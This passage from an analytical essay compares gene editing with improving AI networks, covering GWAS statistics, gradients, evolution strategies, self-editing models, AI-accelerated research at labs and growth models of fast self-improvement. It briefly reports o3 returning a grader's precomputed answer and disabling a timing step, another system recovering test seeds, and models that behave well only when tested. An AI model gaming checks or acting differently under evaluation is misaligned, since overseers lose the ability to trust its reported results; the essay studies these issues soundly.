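Fan and colleagues report no random-search control, so it is hard to say how much the 27B model understood. Its session 2 edit used a direction measured from its own activity, and Astra's work on the smaller model suggests that measured directions beat random ones by a wide margin. The better edit, from session 8, needed much less insight because it added a single number to one type of weight throughout the network. These models have perhaps 15 types of weight, so trying six sizes of change for each would take about 90 tests. A session allows up to 80 edits (20 runs of four), so a blind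 search over uniform changes might well have found the same edit within a session or two.

In both studies the winning edits changed how fast linear-attention layers forget, but in opposite directions. The large model made all its layers forget faster. The small model's successful edits mostly slowed forgetting in the first layer, by subtracting 2 or 3 from the logarithm of its forgetting rate. Subtracting 2 cuts the rate to about a seventh. Both results can be right, since the models differ in size and the edits affected different layers, but the disagreement is a reason not to put much weight on either model's account of why its edit worked.

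Search can partly make up for a lack of understanding, but it takes many runs. On MATH-500, even the best of dozens of runs in which the small model edited itself came nowhere near the score Astra reached by editing the same model in one long session. On GSM8K, where almost anything that stopped the repetition helped, the small model nearly caught up. An informed editor is more useful when the fault is less obvious.

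Scale mattered most when the model had to run the experiment itself. With the same tools as the 27B model, the 4B and 9B models ignored or misdesigned their tests and ended up with networks that solved nothing. The 0.8B model was probably a worse editor than either, but a program tested its edits and rejected most of the bad ones. A self-editing system evidently doesn't need a capable model if it has a good testing procedure, at least while there are easy faults to fix. A capable model can carry out more of that procedure itself, including deciding to leave its weights alone.

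Neither study showed a recursive loop. Ling and colleagues tested for one by comparing their usual procedure with a version in which the original model proposed every edit and only the solver changed. The two did about equally well on average. The edits had made the model better at finishing mathematics problems but no better at proposing further edits.

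## What it costs to find an improvement in a genome and in a network

To improve a genome or a network by editing it, people first have to find out which changes would help. Geneticists do this mainly by comparing existing people. Engineers can calculate the effect of a small change to each weight in a network, which takes far less work. But this calculation applies only to weights, which may not be the part of an AI system most like a genome.

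### What corresponds to the genome

A genome and a file of weights are both long lists that nobody designed and few people can interpret, but they store different things. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections. According to *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, it takes 37 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to, so a list of 10¹⁴ connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A person can therefore inherit only rules for growing a brain, although a worm with 302 neurons could inherit a complete wiring diagram.

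In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) built a small model of such rules. They trained a "genomic" network with about 2,000 weights to generate the 600,000 weights of a second network, which recognised handwritten digits. The genomic network took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. The generated network identified 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained one. Each weight in the small network helps to set hundreds of connections in the large one, so changing it has scattered effects. Changing a gene that guides brain development may have scattered effects for a similar reason, although Shuvaev and colleagues don't present their model as a realistic account of development.

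On this view, the genome resembles training code and architecture, and trained weights resemble the connections in an adult brain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy had called the initial training of language models "crappy evolution" because it gives a model built-in knowledge, as evolution gives a newborn zebra the ability to run. Patel answered that a model's weights are more like a brain, which doesn't exist in the sperm and egg, and that evolution seems to have found the algorithm for learning. Karpathy largely agreed. In another interview with Patel, Adam Marblestone suggested that evolution may have given different brain areas different things to learn at different ages, which would be like "a lot of Python code".

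How well this mapping fits depends on how much of the brain's ability is innate. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* argues that large parts of the brain at first produce useless signals and become useful only through learning. *A critique of pure learning* emphasises innate abilities, such as colts walking within hours of birth, and treats training a network as a combination of evolution and learning. *The Genomic Code* (2024) describes the genome itself as a network, in which genes are the nodes and evolution has set the weights of the links between them.

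These mappings lead to different comparisons:

- If the genome corresponds to the weights, gene editing corresponds to weight editing, and AI has the great advantage that engineers can calculate gradients.
- If the genome corresponds to the training code, adjusting weights corresponds to learning, which people already do at school. The counterpart of gene editing is then a change to the code. People can read the code, but they may need a whole training run to test each change.
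- If training does the work of both evolution and learning, developers can repeat in months something that took evolution hundreds of millions of years.

For intelligence, the second mapping fits best, because the genome is far too small to store what an adult knows. It is still imperfect, because developers can start a successor from a copy of a trained model's weights, while no child inherits the connections in a parent's brain.

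### How many people it takes to find one variant

The cost of finding a genetic variant depends on *q*², the share of the trait's variance that the variant explains. In a GWAS of *n* people, the variant's test statistic has an average of about √(*nq*²) and a random error with a standard deviation of 1. (Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic power calculator*, give the equivalent formula for its square.) To meet the usual threshold of *p* < 5 × 10⁻⁸, the statistic has to exceed 5.45, the value used in *Leveraging large-scale biobank EHRs to enhance pharmacogenetics of cardiometabolic disease medications*. For an 80% chance of exceeding it, the average has to be 0.84 higher still:

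√(*nq*²) = 5.45 + 0.84 = 6.29, so *n* ≈ 40/*q*².

In the invented population, where a thousand variants affect height, each one explains 0.08% of the variance. A study needs 50,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting a given variant, and 37,000 for an even chance. The variants with the largest known effects on schooling explain about 0.04% each, so the same 80% chance of detecting one requires 100,000 people. For a variant that explains 0.001% of the variance (*q*² = 0.00001), it requires about four million.

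The rule agrees with calculations for real studies. According to *Treatment- and population-specific genetic risk factors for anti-drug antibodies against interferon-beta*, 2,000 patients give 80% power to detect a variant that explains 1.96% of the variance, and the rule gives 2%.

In practice, researchers often need more people than this. They may have measured only a neighbour of the causal variant, and *q*² is then multiplied by the square of the correlation between the two, as *Genome-Wide Scan for Five Brain Oscillatory Phenotypes Identifies a New QTL* explains. With a correlation of 0.9, a study that needed four million people needs 4.9 million. A rare change, carried by 0.1% of the copies in a population, explains 1/250 as much variance as an equally strong change carried by half the copies, so finding it takes 250 times as many people.

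To find most of the variants behind a polygenic trait, a study needs a sample size proportional to their number. Wu and colleagues model a trait in which common variants account for 40% of the variance. If there are 6,000 causal variants, a study of 100,000 people detects 5% of them on average, and a study of 10 million detects 83%. If there are only 60, a study of 100,000 is enough to detect 83%. This is also why early studies of many traits were so disappointing. *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* describes how studies discover almost nothing until they pass a certain size, after which discoveries increase rapidly.

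### What one backward pass measures

Researchers running a GWAS estimate the effects of a million variants from the same participants, so each estimate takes fewer resources than it appears from these numbers. But they have to infer each effect by comparing people who also differ in thousands of other ways. A network's developers don't need to make such inferences, because they know every arithmetic step between a weight and the output.

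Backpropagation uses those steps to calculate the gradient. During a forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass needs two more calculations of the same size for each weight matrix. One finds how each weight in the matrix affects the error, and the other passes the error back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, as How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows. The research group Epoch AI finds that the ratio is usually close to two but ranges from one to three depending on the network.

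If engineers instead changed the weights one at a time and ran the network after each change, a model with 7 billion weights would need 7 billion forward passes. For a single text of 1,000 tokens, that would take as much computation as training the model on about 2.3 trillion tokens. Backpropagation gets the same information using as much computation as three forward passes.

The gradient also avoids the problem of correlated neighbours, because it gives the effect of changing one weight while the others stay the same. Geneticists could calculate something similar if they had an exact mathematical model of how a person develops from DNA.

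The gradient partly removes the obstacle of opacity because it gives the exact effect of a very small change to the weights on a measured error. Training can therefore change billions of weights at once in a coordinated way, even though the gradient doesn't reveal what any weight is for.

### What the gradient leaves out

The gradient is accurate only near the current weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and the input and both weights are 1. According to the gradient, raising each weight by 0.1 should add 0.2 to the output, but it actually adds 0.21. Raising each by 1 should add 2 but adds 3. If both weights start at zero, the gradient is zero, because changing either one alone has no effect. Raising both to 1 would raise the output from zero to 1, but the change estimated from the gradient is zero.

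Training also needs a goal that a computer can measure, and some goals are hard to express that way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model's answer to a question agree with its separate answer about whether it knew the answer. Ordinary training computes the error of each answer separately, which gives no gradient for the agreement between two answers, so the researchers used a method that doesn't need gradients. A goal that is easy to measure can be worse, because the model may learn to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

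Most importantly, developers can't use the gradient to choose a goal, data or architecture. They can use it to make a model better at predicting a given set of texts, but not to learn whether other texts would have produced a more capable model or whether the network should have had more layers. To find that out, they usually have to train a network each way and compare the results.

These comparisons have the same statistical problem as a GWAS. Two runs of the same training code give slightly different results because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. If a new method improves the score by half the standard deviation between runs, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance threshold takes about 63 runs of each method. If the improvement is two standard deviations, four runs of each are enough. As in genetics, halving the effect quadruples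 the sample size needed.

Developers do have two advantages over geneticists here. They decide which training run gets which method, so they don't have to worry, as geneticists do, that an unmeasured variant nearby caused the difference. They also test a few promising ideas instead of a million variants, so they don't need such a strict threshold for statistical significance.

### Searching without gradients

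Evolution strategies improve a network using forward passes alone. The computer makes a set of copies, adds different random noise to the weights of each and scores them on a task. It then moves the original weights towards the noise in the copies that did well and away from the noise in those that did badly:

*θ*′ = *θ* + *α* × (1/*N*) Σₙ *Z*ₙ*ε*ₙ,

where *θ* is the list of weights, *N* is the number of copies, *ε*ₙ is the noise added to copy *n*, *Z*ₙ is how far its score is above or below average, and *α* sets the size of the step.

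This is the closest thing in machine learning to a GWAS, because the sum measures how strongly random differences in each weight go with differences in the score, much as a GWAS does for each variant. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) needed only 30 copies per step for models with up to 8 billion weights, far fewer than one would expect for so many weights. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million weights.

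One test of the method used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The method raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%. The best result from standard reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, was 32.5%.

With so few copies, the method gives almost no information about any particular weight. Even if the scores contained no other noise, 30 copies of a model with 7 billion weights would give a direction that overlapped the true gradient by less than 0.01%. The useful part of each step accumulates over many steps, while most of the random remainder apparently does little harm to performance on this task. A polygenic score similarly predicts a trait well from thousands of individually unreliable slopes.

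That seems to depend on the network having already learned a great deal. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that training a language model from scratch this way takes a very large number of copies. The remainder may also harm other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticises Qiu and colleagues for not thoroughly examining how their models deteriorated as training continued, and for relying mostly on one dataset.

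Some evidence suggests that good changes are so common in large models that engineers could find them by guessing. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to all the weights of Qwen models that ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The larger the model, the more often the noise improved its score on a given task. They then generated up to 5,000 noisy versions of a model, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat standard training methods.

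But these gains don't require any change to the weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) instead added a fixed random number to the score the model gave each possible next token. Voting among 50 selected versions made this way raised a model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%. Adding noise to the weights reached 80.7%, with five times as many versions to choose from. Voting among 50 varied answers from the unchanged model gave 77.7%, so most of the improvement on this test came from voting among varied answers. This objection doesn't apply to the results of Qiu and colleagues, because their method produces a single improved model.

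Gan and Isola also found something that looks like pleiotropy. The noise that most improved performance on one task tended to worsen performance on others, and the noisy versions' rankings agreed less across tasks in larger models. Part of this disagreement could come from chance variation in the scores.

### Copying, testing and waiting

Exact copies make an edit to a network much easier to test. An engineer can give the same questions to a copy with the edit and a copy without it, so the edit is the only systematic difference between them. Suppose the edit corrects 3% of the answers and makes 2% wrong that were right, for a net gain of one percentage point. About 4,000 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting that gain. Nobody can raise the same child with and without a genetic variant, so every genetic comparison also includes other differences between people.

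Working on copies also makes a failed change to a network easy to discard. For each altered copy, Qiu and colleagues stored only the short number that had generated its noise, which let them regenerate the noise and subtract it after the test. They could also test all the copies at the same time. A person, by contrast, lives with a DNA edit for life and may pass it on to children.

| | Human DNA | A network's weights | Training code and architecture |
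|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the effect of a small change | Up to millions of people | One forward and one backward pass | One or more training runs |
| Making many changes at once | Risky | Routine | Easy, but hard to tell which ones helped |
| Undoing a change | Rarely possible | Reload the old file | Restore the old code |
| Time before testing the result | Years to decades | Minutes to days | Days to months |

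The largest difference unrelated to opacity may be generation time. Small models can be trained quickly, but a large one can take months. If a human generation takes 25 years and a training run takes three months, developers can complete 100 runs, each building on the last, in one human generation. If a round of fine-tuning takes a day, they can complete about 9,000 rounds in that time.

AI could keep pace with human enhancement even if AI methods were as polygenic as height and each new training run gained only a hundredth as much as each human generation. Repeated embryo selection in the laboratory could shorten human generations, but researchers would still have to wait to see how the children turned out.

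### Where networks are harder to improve

In some respects a genome is easier to improve than a network. The effects of common variants on height and schooling mostly add up, whereas weights in successive layers multiply one another's effects. Two large edits to a network that each help on their own may therefore do harm together. Gradient training limits this problem by taking small steps, but an AI that picked a few large edits by inspection would have to test them in combination.

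Living people also already carry the variants in a GWAS, and natural selection has kept most of the very harmful ones rare. A new setting of the weights has not been through any such selection. When Ling and colleagues tested 352 random edits on school-level mathematics, 78 lowered the score below the range that chance normally produces. Only 24 raised it above that range, and chance alone would have produced about 18 of those.

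Side effects are easier to look for in a network than in a genome, but also easier to miss. Developers can run thousands of tests in a day, while some effects of a DNA edit might not appear until old age. But the tests cover only what somebody thought to measure, and Ling and colleagues warn that self-editing may introduce behaviour that a mathematics benchmark doesn't detect. Geneticists, by contrast, can look up a common variant in databases that record hundreds of traits in people who already carry it, including many that nobody had connected with the variant.

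Finally, genetic discoveries last longer than discoveries about a network's weights. A causal variant for height will still be at the same site in the next generation, although its effect may vary with ancestry and environment. When developers replace a network with one trained from new random weights, they have to search for useful edits again.

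## How laboratories improve models whose weights they cannot read

Training methods, unlike edits to weights, carry over when developers train a new network from scratch. Most progress in AI has come from better methods and more computing power, neither of which required developers to know what individual weights do.

### Getting more from the same computing power

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance developers get from a given amount of computing power. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to predict text to a given accuracy had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by nearly two-thirds each year.

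Part of the gain came from the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Its inventors at Google wanted a network that could process all the words of a text at once, which suits the chips that train networks, and showed that it worked by training it to translate. Another part came from balancing the size of a network against the amount of text it learns from. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted curves to the results. Without having to interpret any weights, they inferred from the curves that the large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind then trained a model with 70 billion weights on more than four times as much text as an earlier one with 280 billion. The smaller model used about as much computing power and performed better.

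Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes progress as mostly incremental. Ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. That resembles Hanson's picture of thousands of small insights, but the gains vary greatly in size. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT removed well-known innovations from small models and found that they accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing an older design with the transformer, whose advantage grew with computing power. So methods were less polygenic than height, at least over that period, and small experiments can badly underestimate the best ones.

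### How much of the research AI does

AI now does much of this work at the leading laboratories, though most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

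Researchers disagree about how much eight times as much code adds to research output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calculates that coding agents must have at least doubled a researcher's total output, assuming that the new code is as good as the old, but others at METR disagree. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported about four times the output they would have had without AI, though the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and its speed by three. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were this large.

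In one example from Anthropic, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash after a routine upgrade. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would have taken a person two or three days. The problem was in the software around the networks, so their opacity made no difference.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its model research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but it relied on ratings by its own models. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026),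 "leading" means Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. The figure doesn't measure how much of the progress Claude produced.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results, and OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than the output of code and experiments.

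### METR's assessment of Anthropic

More code and more experiments do not necessarily produce better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure directly how much the models improve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

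The main published measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores on one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models rose on this index before and since October 2025.

| Estimate | Current rate of improvement, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
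| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A rate of 1.9 means that one year brings nearly as much progress as two years did before. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may reflect earlier Anthropic figures that were too low, or Anthropic models that are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos.

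METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life".

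Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the redacted items, so a leading laboratory's most recent efficiency figures exist but are secret. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

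The gap between public and private information has already mattered once. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR calculated from the report's private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

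Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, derives a rough figure for algorithmic progress from METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose that training compute and efficiency each used to quadruple every year, so that each supplied two of effective compute's four doublings. If effective compute now doubles eight times a year and training compute still supplies only two of those doublings, efficiency must supply the other six, which means it is improving three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast.

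New methods take both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, improving efficiency *k* times as fast with the same computing power takes *k*² times as much work. By Cotra's estimate, AI would therefore have to speed up researchers by a factor of four to nine. The factor might be as high as ten, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. But small changes in METR's estimate greatly change the speedup required. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, efficiency in this example has to improve 1.8 times as fast, and researchers need a speedup of only about three.

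*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that there is too little evidence to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of it comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR's assessment is an improvement on these releases because outsiders saw internal data, but it also required Anthropic's consent.

### Proposing, testing and keeping changes

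AI systems can often improve a method by proposing changes, testing them and keeping the ones that help. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test of this skill, asking it to make a program that trains a small network run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as speedups of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the original program was.

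In April 2026 Anthropic also gave Claude agents a more open-ended problem, how a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. On the project's scale, 0% was the performance of the weak supervisor alone, and 100% was the performance of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

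An agent can also improve the text that a model works from. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that leaves the weights unchanged and edits a store of instructions, skills and notes on past attempts. Copies of the model try a set of training tasks. The model then reads the records of the failures, works out what went wrong and revises the instructions. It repeats the failed tasks and some that it had passed, and keeps a revision only if it fixes failures without causing new ones. The notes also guide later revisions, so the system can get better at improving itself as well as at the tasks.

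Zhu and colleagues tested Recursa on legal questions whose answers depend on a law firm's own documents. The share of new tasks on which it met every requirement rose from 30% to 55% with one model and from 35% to 46% with another, according to the company's own results. Recursa's changes are in plain language, so people can check them against the source documents, which nobody can do with a change to the weights.

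Any system that keeps whatever raises a score may keep tricks. In 2025 METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to speed up a program for graphics chips. In one attempt, o3 found the correct answer that the grading software had already computed, returned it as its own and disabled a step that the timer relied on. Astra did something milder when it recovered random seeds in the WEBench tests. A programmer can spot this kind of trick by reading the code. If developers train a model on a score that it can raise by cheating, the habit of cheating ends up in the weights, where it is much harder to find. Opacity therefore matters more when developers use a flawed test to train a model than when they use it to choose between versions of a program.

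### Where looking inside has helped

Some improvements did come from studying what happens inside networks, and one of the clearest is in compression. To save memory, developers often store a model's numbers with 8 bits each instead of 16, which leaves only 256 possible values. This worked well for small language models but ruined large ones. In 2022 Tim Dettmers and colleagues found that this was because a few dimensions of the activity had values up to 20 times larger than elsewhere. If the 256 values have to cover everything from −60 to 60, they are about 0.47 apart, and an ordinary value of 0.2 is rounded to zero. They kept the unusual dimensions, about 0.1% of the total, at 16 bits and stored the rest at 8. A model with 175 billion weights then needed about half as much memory, with no measurable loss of performance. Yu and colleagues later found that a very simple compression method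 could compete with elaborate ones if it protected the super weights and the enormous numbers they produce.

A discovery about attention changed the design of some models. Language models can save memory on a long text by keeping only the most recent tokens (words or pieces of words), but they broke down as soon as they lost the first few. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that much of the models' attention went to those first tokens, whatever they were. An attention head has to divide a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can see, so even when none of them is useful, the attention has to go somewhere it does no harm. Keeping just the first four tokens along with the recent ones let models process texts of up to four million tokens. In the open models that OpenAI released in 2025, each head has an extra learned number that absorbs unwanted attention.

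Researchers can also use their knowledge of a network's activity while training it. In 2025 a team that included Anthropic researchers fine-tuned models on data that would have made them more flattering or more malicious. During training, they added the persona vector for the unwanted trait to the models' activity. Because the vector already pushed the models towards the trait, training built less of it into the weights. Once the researchers removed the vector, the models showed less of the trait than models fine-tuned on the same data without it, and they kept most of their general ability.

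In each case, researchers found one odd or measurable feature, such as a few huge values, and worked around it without needing a full account of any network. The first two discoveries mainly made models cheaper to run or able to handle longer texts, and the third prevented a side effect. These improvements were useful but much smaller than the gains from new designs and more computing power.

The AI company doubleAI claims more in *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), which describes an agent that reads a network's internal state during training, diagnoses what the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, the training objective, the update rule or the architecture in response. The agent also invents its own measuring tools and writes short programs, which it inserts into the network as extra layers. Ordinary gradient training can then set how much the network relies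 on each program.

In one experiment, a network learned to carry out textbook algorithms on inputs of certain sizes but failed on the sizes in between, even after twice as much training. According to doubleAI, the extra layers the agent added raised accuracy on those sizes from 33% to 79%. The company also let the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash act as the agent and work on itself, and its accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71%.

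These are early results from the company that built the system. Textbook algorithms, like modular addition, are a favourable case because an exact program exists for each. The competition result is more interesting because no short program solves such problems, but the competitions are short, so seven points may amount to only a few questions. The agent also combines diagnosis with search, ranking many candidate programs and keeping the best. To find out how much reading the network helped, researchers would have to compare the agent with one that tried as many programs without looking inside.

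### When success is hard to measure

Critics often object that trial and error works only where success is easy to measure. Much of the evidence so far does come from such cases. Zhu and colleagues observe that researchers mostly test self-improving systems on coding, mathematics and games. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica says it is unclear how well the finding applies to more complex work. In the ABC News article, the computer scientist John Thickstun says that years of trying to use AI models to improve new ones have brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. The physicist Anthony Aguirre replies that companies are now much closer to such leaps.

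How well a model chooses what to work on is especially hard to score. Anthropic tried to measure this using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases and those of Mythos Preview in 64%. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If those percentages hold generally, researchers would have to go wrong in more than about two-thirds of their decisions for Mythos Preview to be the better guide overall.

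The objection is weaker than it sounds, because training towards an easily measured goal can produce abilities that nobody measured. Predicting the next word is easy to score, and training on it has produced models that can translate, explain jokes and write poetry. If most research progress is as incremental as Anthropic says, AI can also speed it up considerably while people still choose the direction. Tests have also become less narrow. Recursa's legal answers, for example, are long and depend on judgment, although the system still needed training tasks with feedback.

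The objection is strongest where failures are hard to see. Chicken breeders could see that their fast-growing birds were lame, but a model's goals may not show in any test, especially if the model can recognise a test and behaves well only then. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much then, and the developers would have to find evidence inside the network.

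## What opacity changes in forecasts of fast self-improvement

Labs already improve networks that nobody can read, so opacity doesn't stop progress. It could still affect whether progress speeds up once AIs do most of the research. Forecasters usually study that question with growth models borrowed from economics. These models have no term for opacity, so its effect on a forecast depends on which of their terms it changes.

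### A growth model for software

Yudkowsky's equation d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*) left *f* unspecified. Many recent forecasts start from a more definite version, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

d*S*/d*t* = *δ* × *R*ᵃ × *S*¹⁻ᵇ.

Here *S* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of work it does with a given amount of computing power. *R* is research effort, and *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *a* is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their progress. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

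If AIs do all the research, better software also means more researchers. Computers that could run a million of them can run two million once efficiency has doubled. With a fixed amount of computing power, *R* is then proportional to *S*, and the growth rate of software is

(d*S*/d*t*)/*S* = *k* × *S*ᵃ⁻ᵇ,

where *k* combines *δ* with the amount of computing power. Progress accelerates if *a* is greater than *b* and slows down if it is smaller. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, puts the same condition as a question. When the total amount of research done so far doubles, how many times does software double? In this model the answer is *a*/*b*, and progress accelerates if that is more than one.

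Suppose that software at first takes a year to double, with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4. Each doubling raises the growth rate by 15%, so the second takes 10.4 months and the third 9.1. Infinitely many of these doublings would take less than eight years in total, so under the equation software becomes infinitely efficient by then. In practice, some limit outside the equation would take over first. If *b* is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and progress slows even though AIs are doing all the research.

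Barely exceeding the threshold makes little difference for a long time. If *a* exceeds *b* by only 0.02, the same infinite series of doublings takes about 73 years. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by economists, similarly concludes that if growth in the whole economy is only just explosive, it may take many decades to unfold.

Models of fast AI self-improvement usually leave out part of what drives AI progress today. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* attributes half of recent AI progress to better software and half to more computing power, then holds computing power constant and simulates only software improvements.

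### Four places where opacity could enter

| Possible effect of opacity | Change in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each researcher discovers less | *δ* halves | Progress still accelerates, but everything takes twice as long |
| Ideas get harder to find more quickly | *b* rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | Progress slows down |
| Each discovery takes more experiments | Research depends more on scarce computing power | A delay, or a ceiling on research effort |
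| Each generation takes longer | Improvements arrive in slower steps | A delay, and no infinite growth by a fixed date |

Complaints about opacity mostly concern researchers' productivity. People who can't see why a network fails waste time on ideas that don't work. But if that waste stays the same as software improves, even a large amount of it only causes a delay.

A rise in *b* could prevent acceleration altogether. Opacity would have this effect only if networks became harder to improve as they became more capable because they were harder to understand. That is possible, since a more capable network probably has more in it to understand. But trial and error needs little understanding, and Epoch AI estimates that efficiency doubled about every eight months during a period in which networks grew enormously.

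Forecasters also have to avoid counting opacity twice. They estimate *δ*, *a* and *b* from the history of AI research, and most of that research was on networks nobody could read. The estimates therefore already include any slowdown that opacity has caused so far. Forecasters who lower these estimates because weights are opaque need a reason to think that opacity will become a bigger obstacle than it has been. If AIs learned to improve networks by reading their weights, progress would be faster than forecasts based on the historical record predict.

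### How far thought can replace experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and AIs can't produce the computing power for the tests by thinking. Suppose that research output is

1/(0.5/*C* + 0.5/*L*),

where *C* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is research labour, and both start at 1. Output then also starts at 1. Doubling the labour raises it to 1.33, and ten times the labour raises it to 1.82. With unlimited labour, the second term in the brackets disappears and output is 2. To go beyond that, the laboratory needs more computers.

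A ceiling like this rules out lasting acceleration. Once research effort stops rising, ideas keep getting harder to find, so the growth rate falls for any positive *b*.

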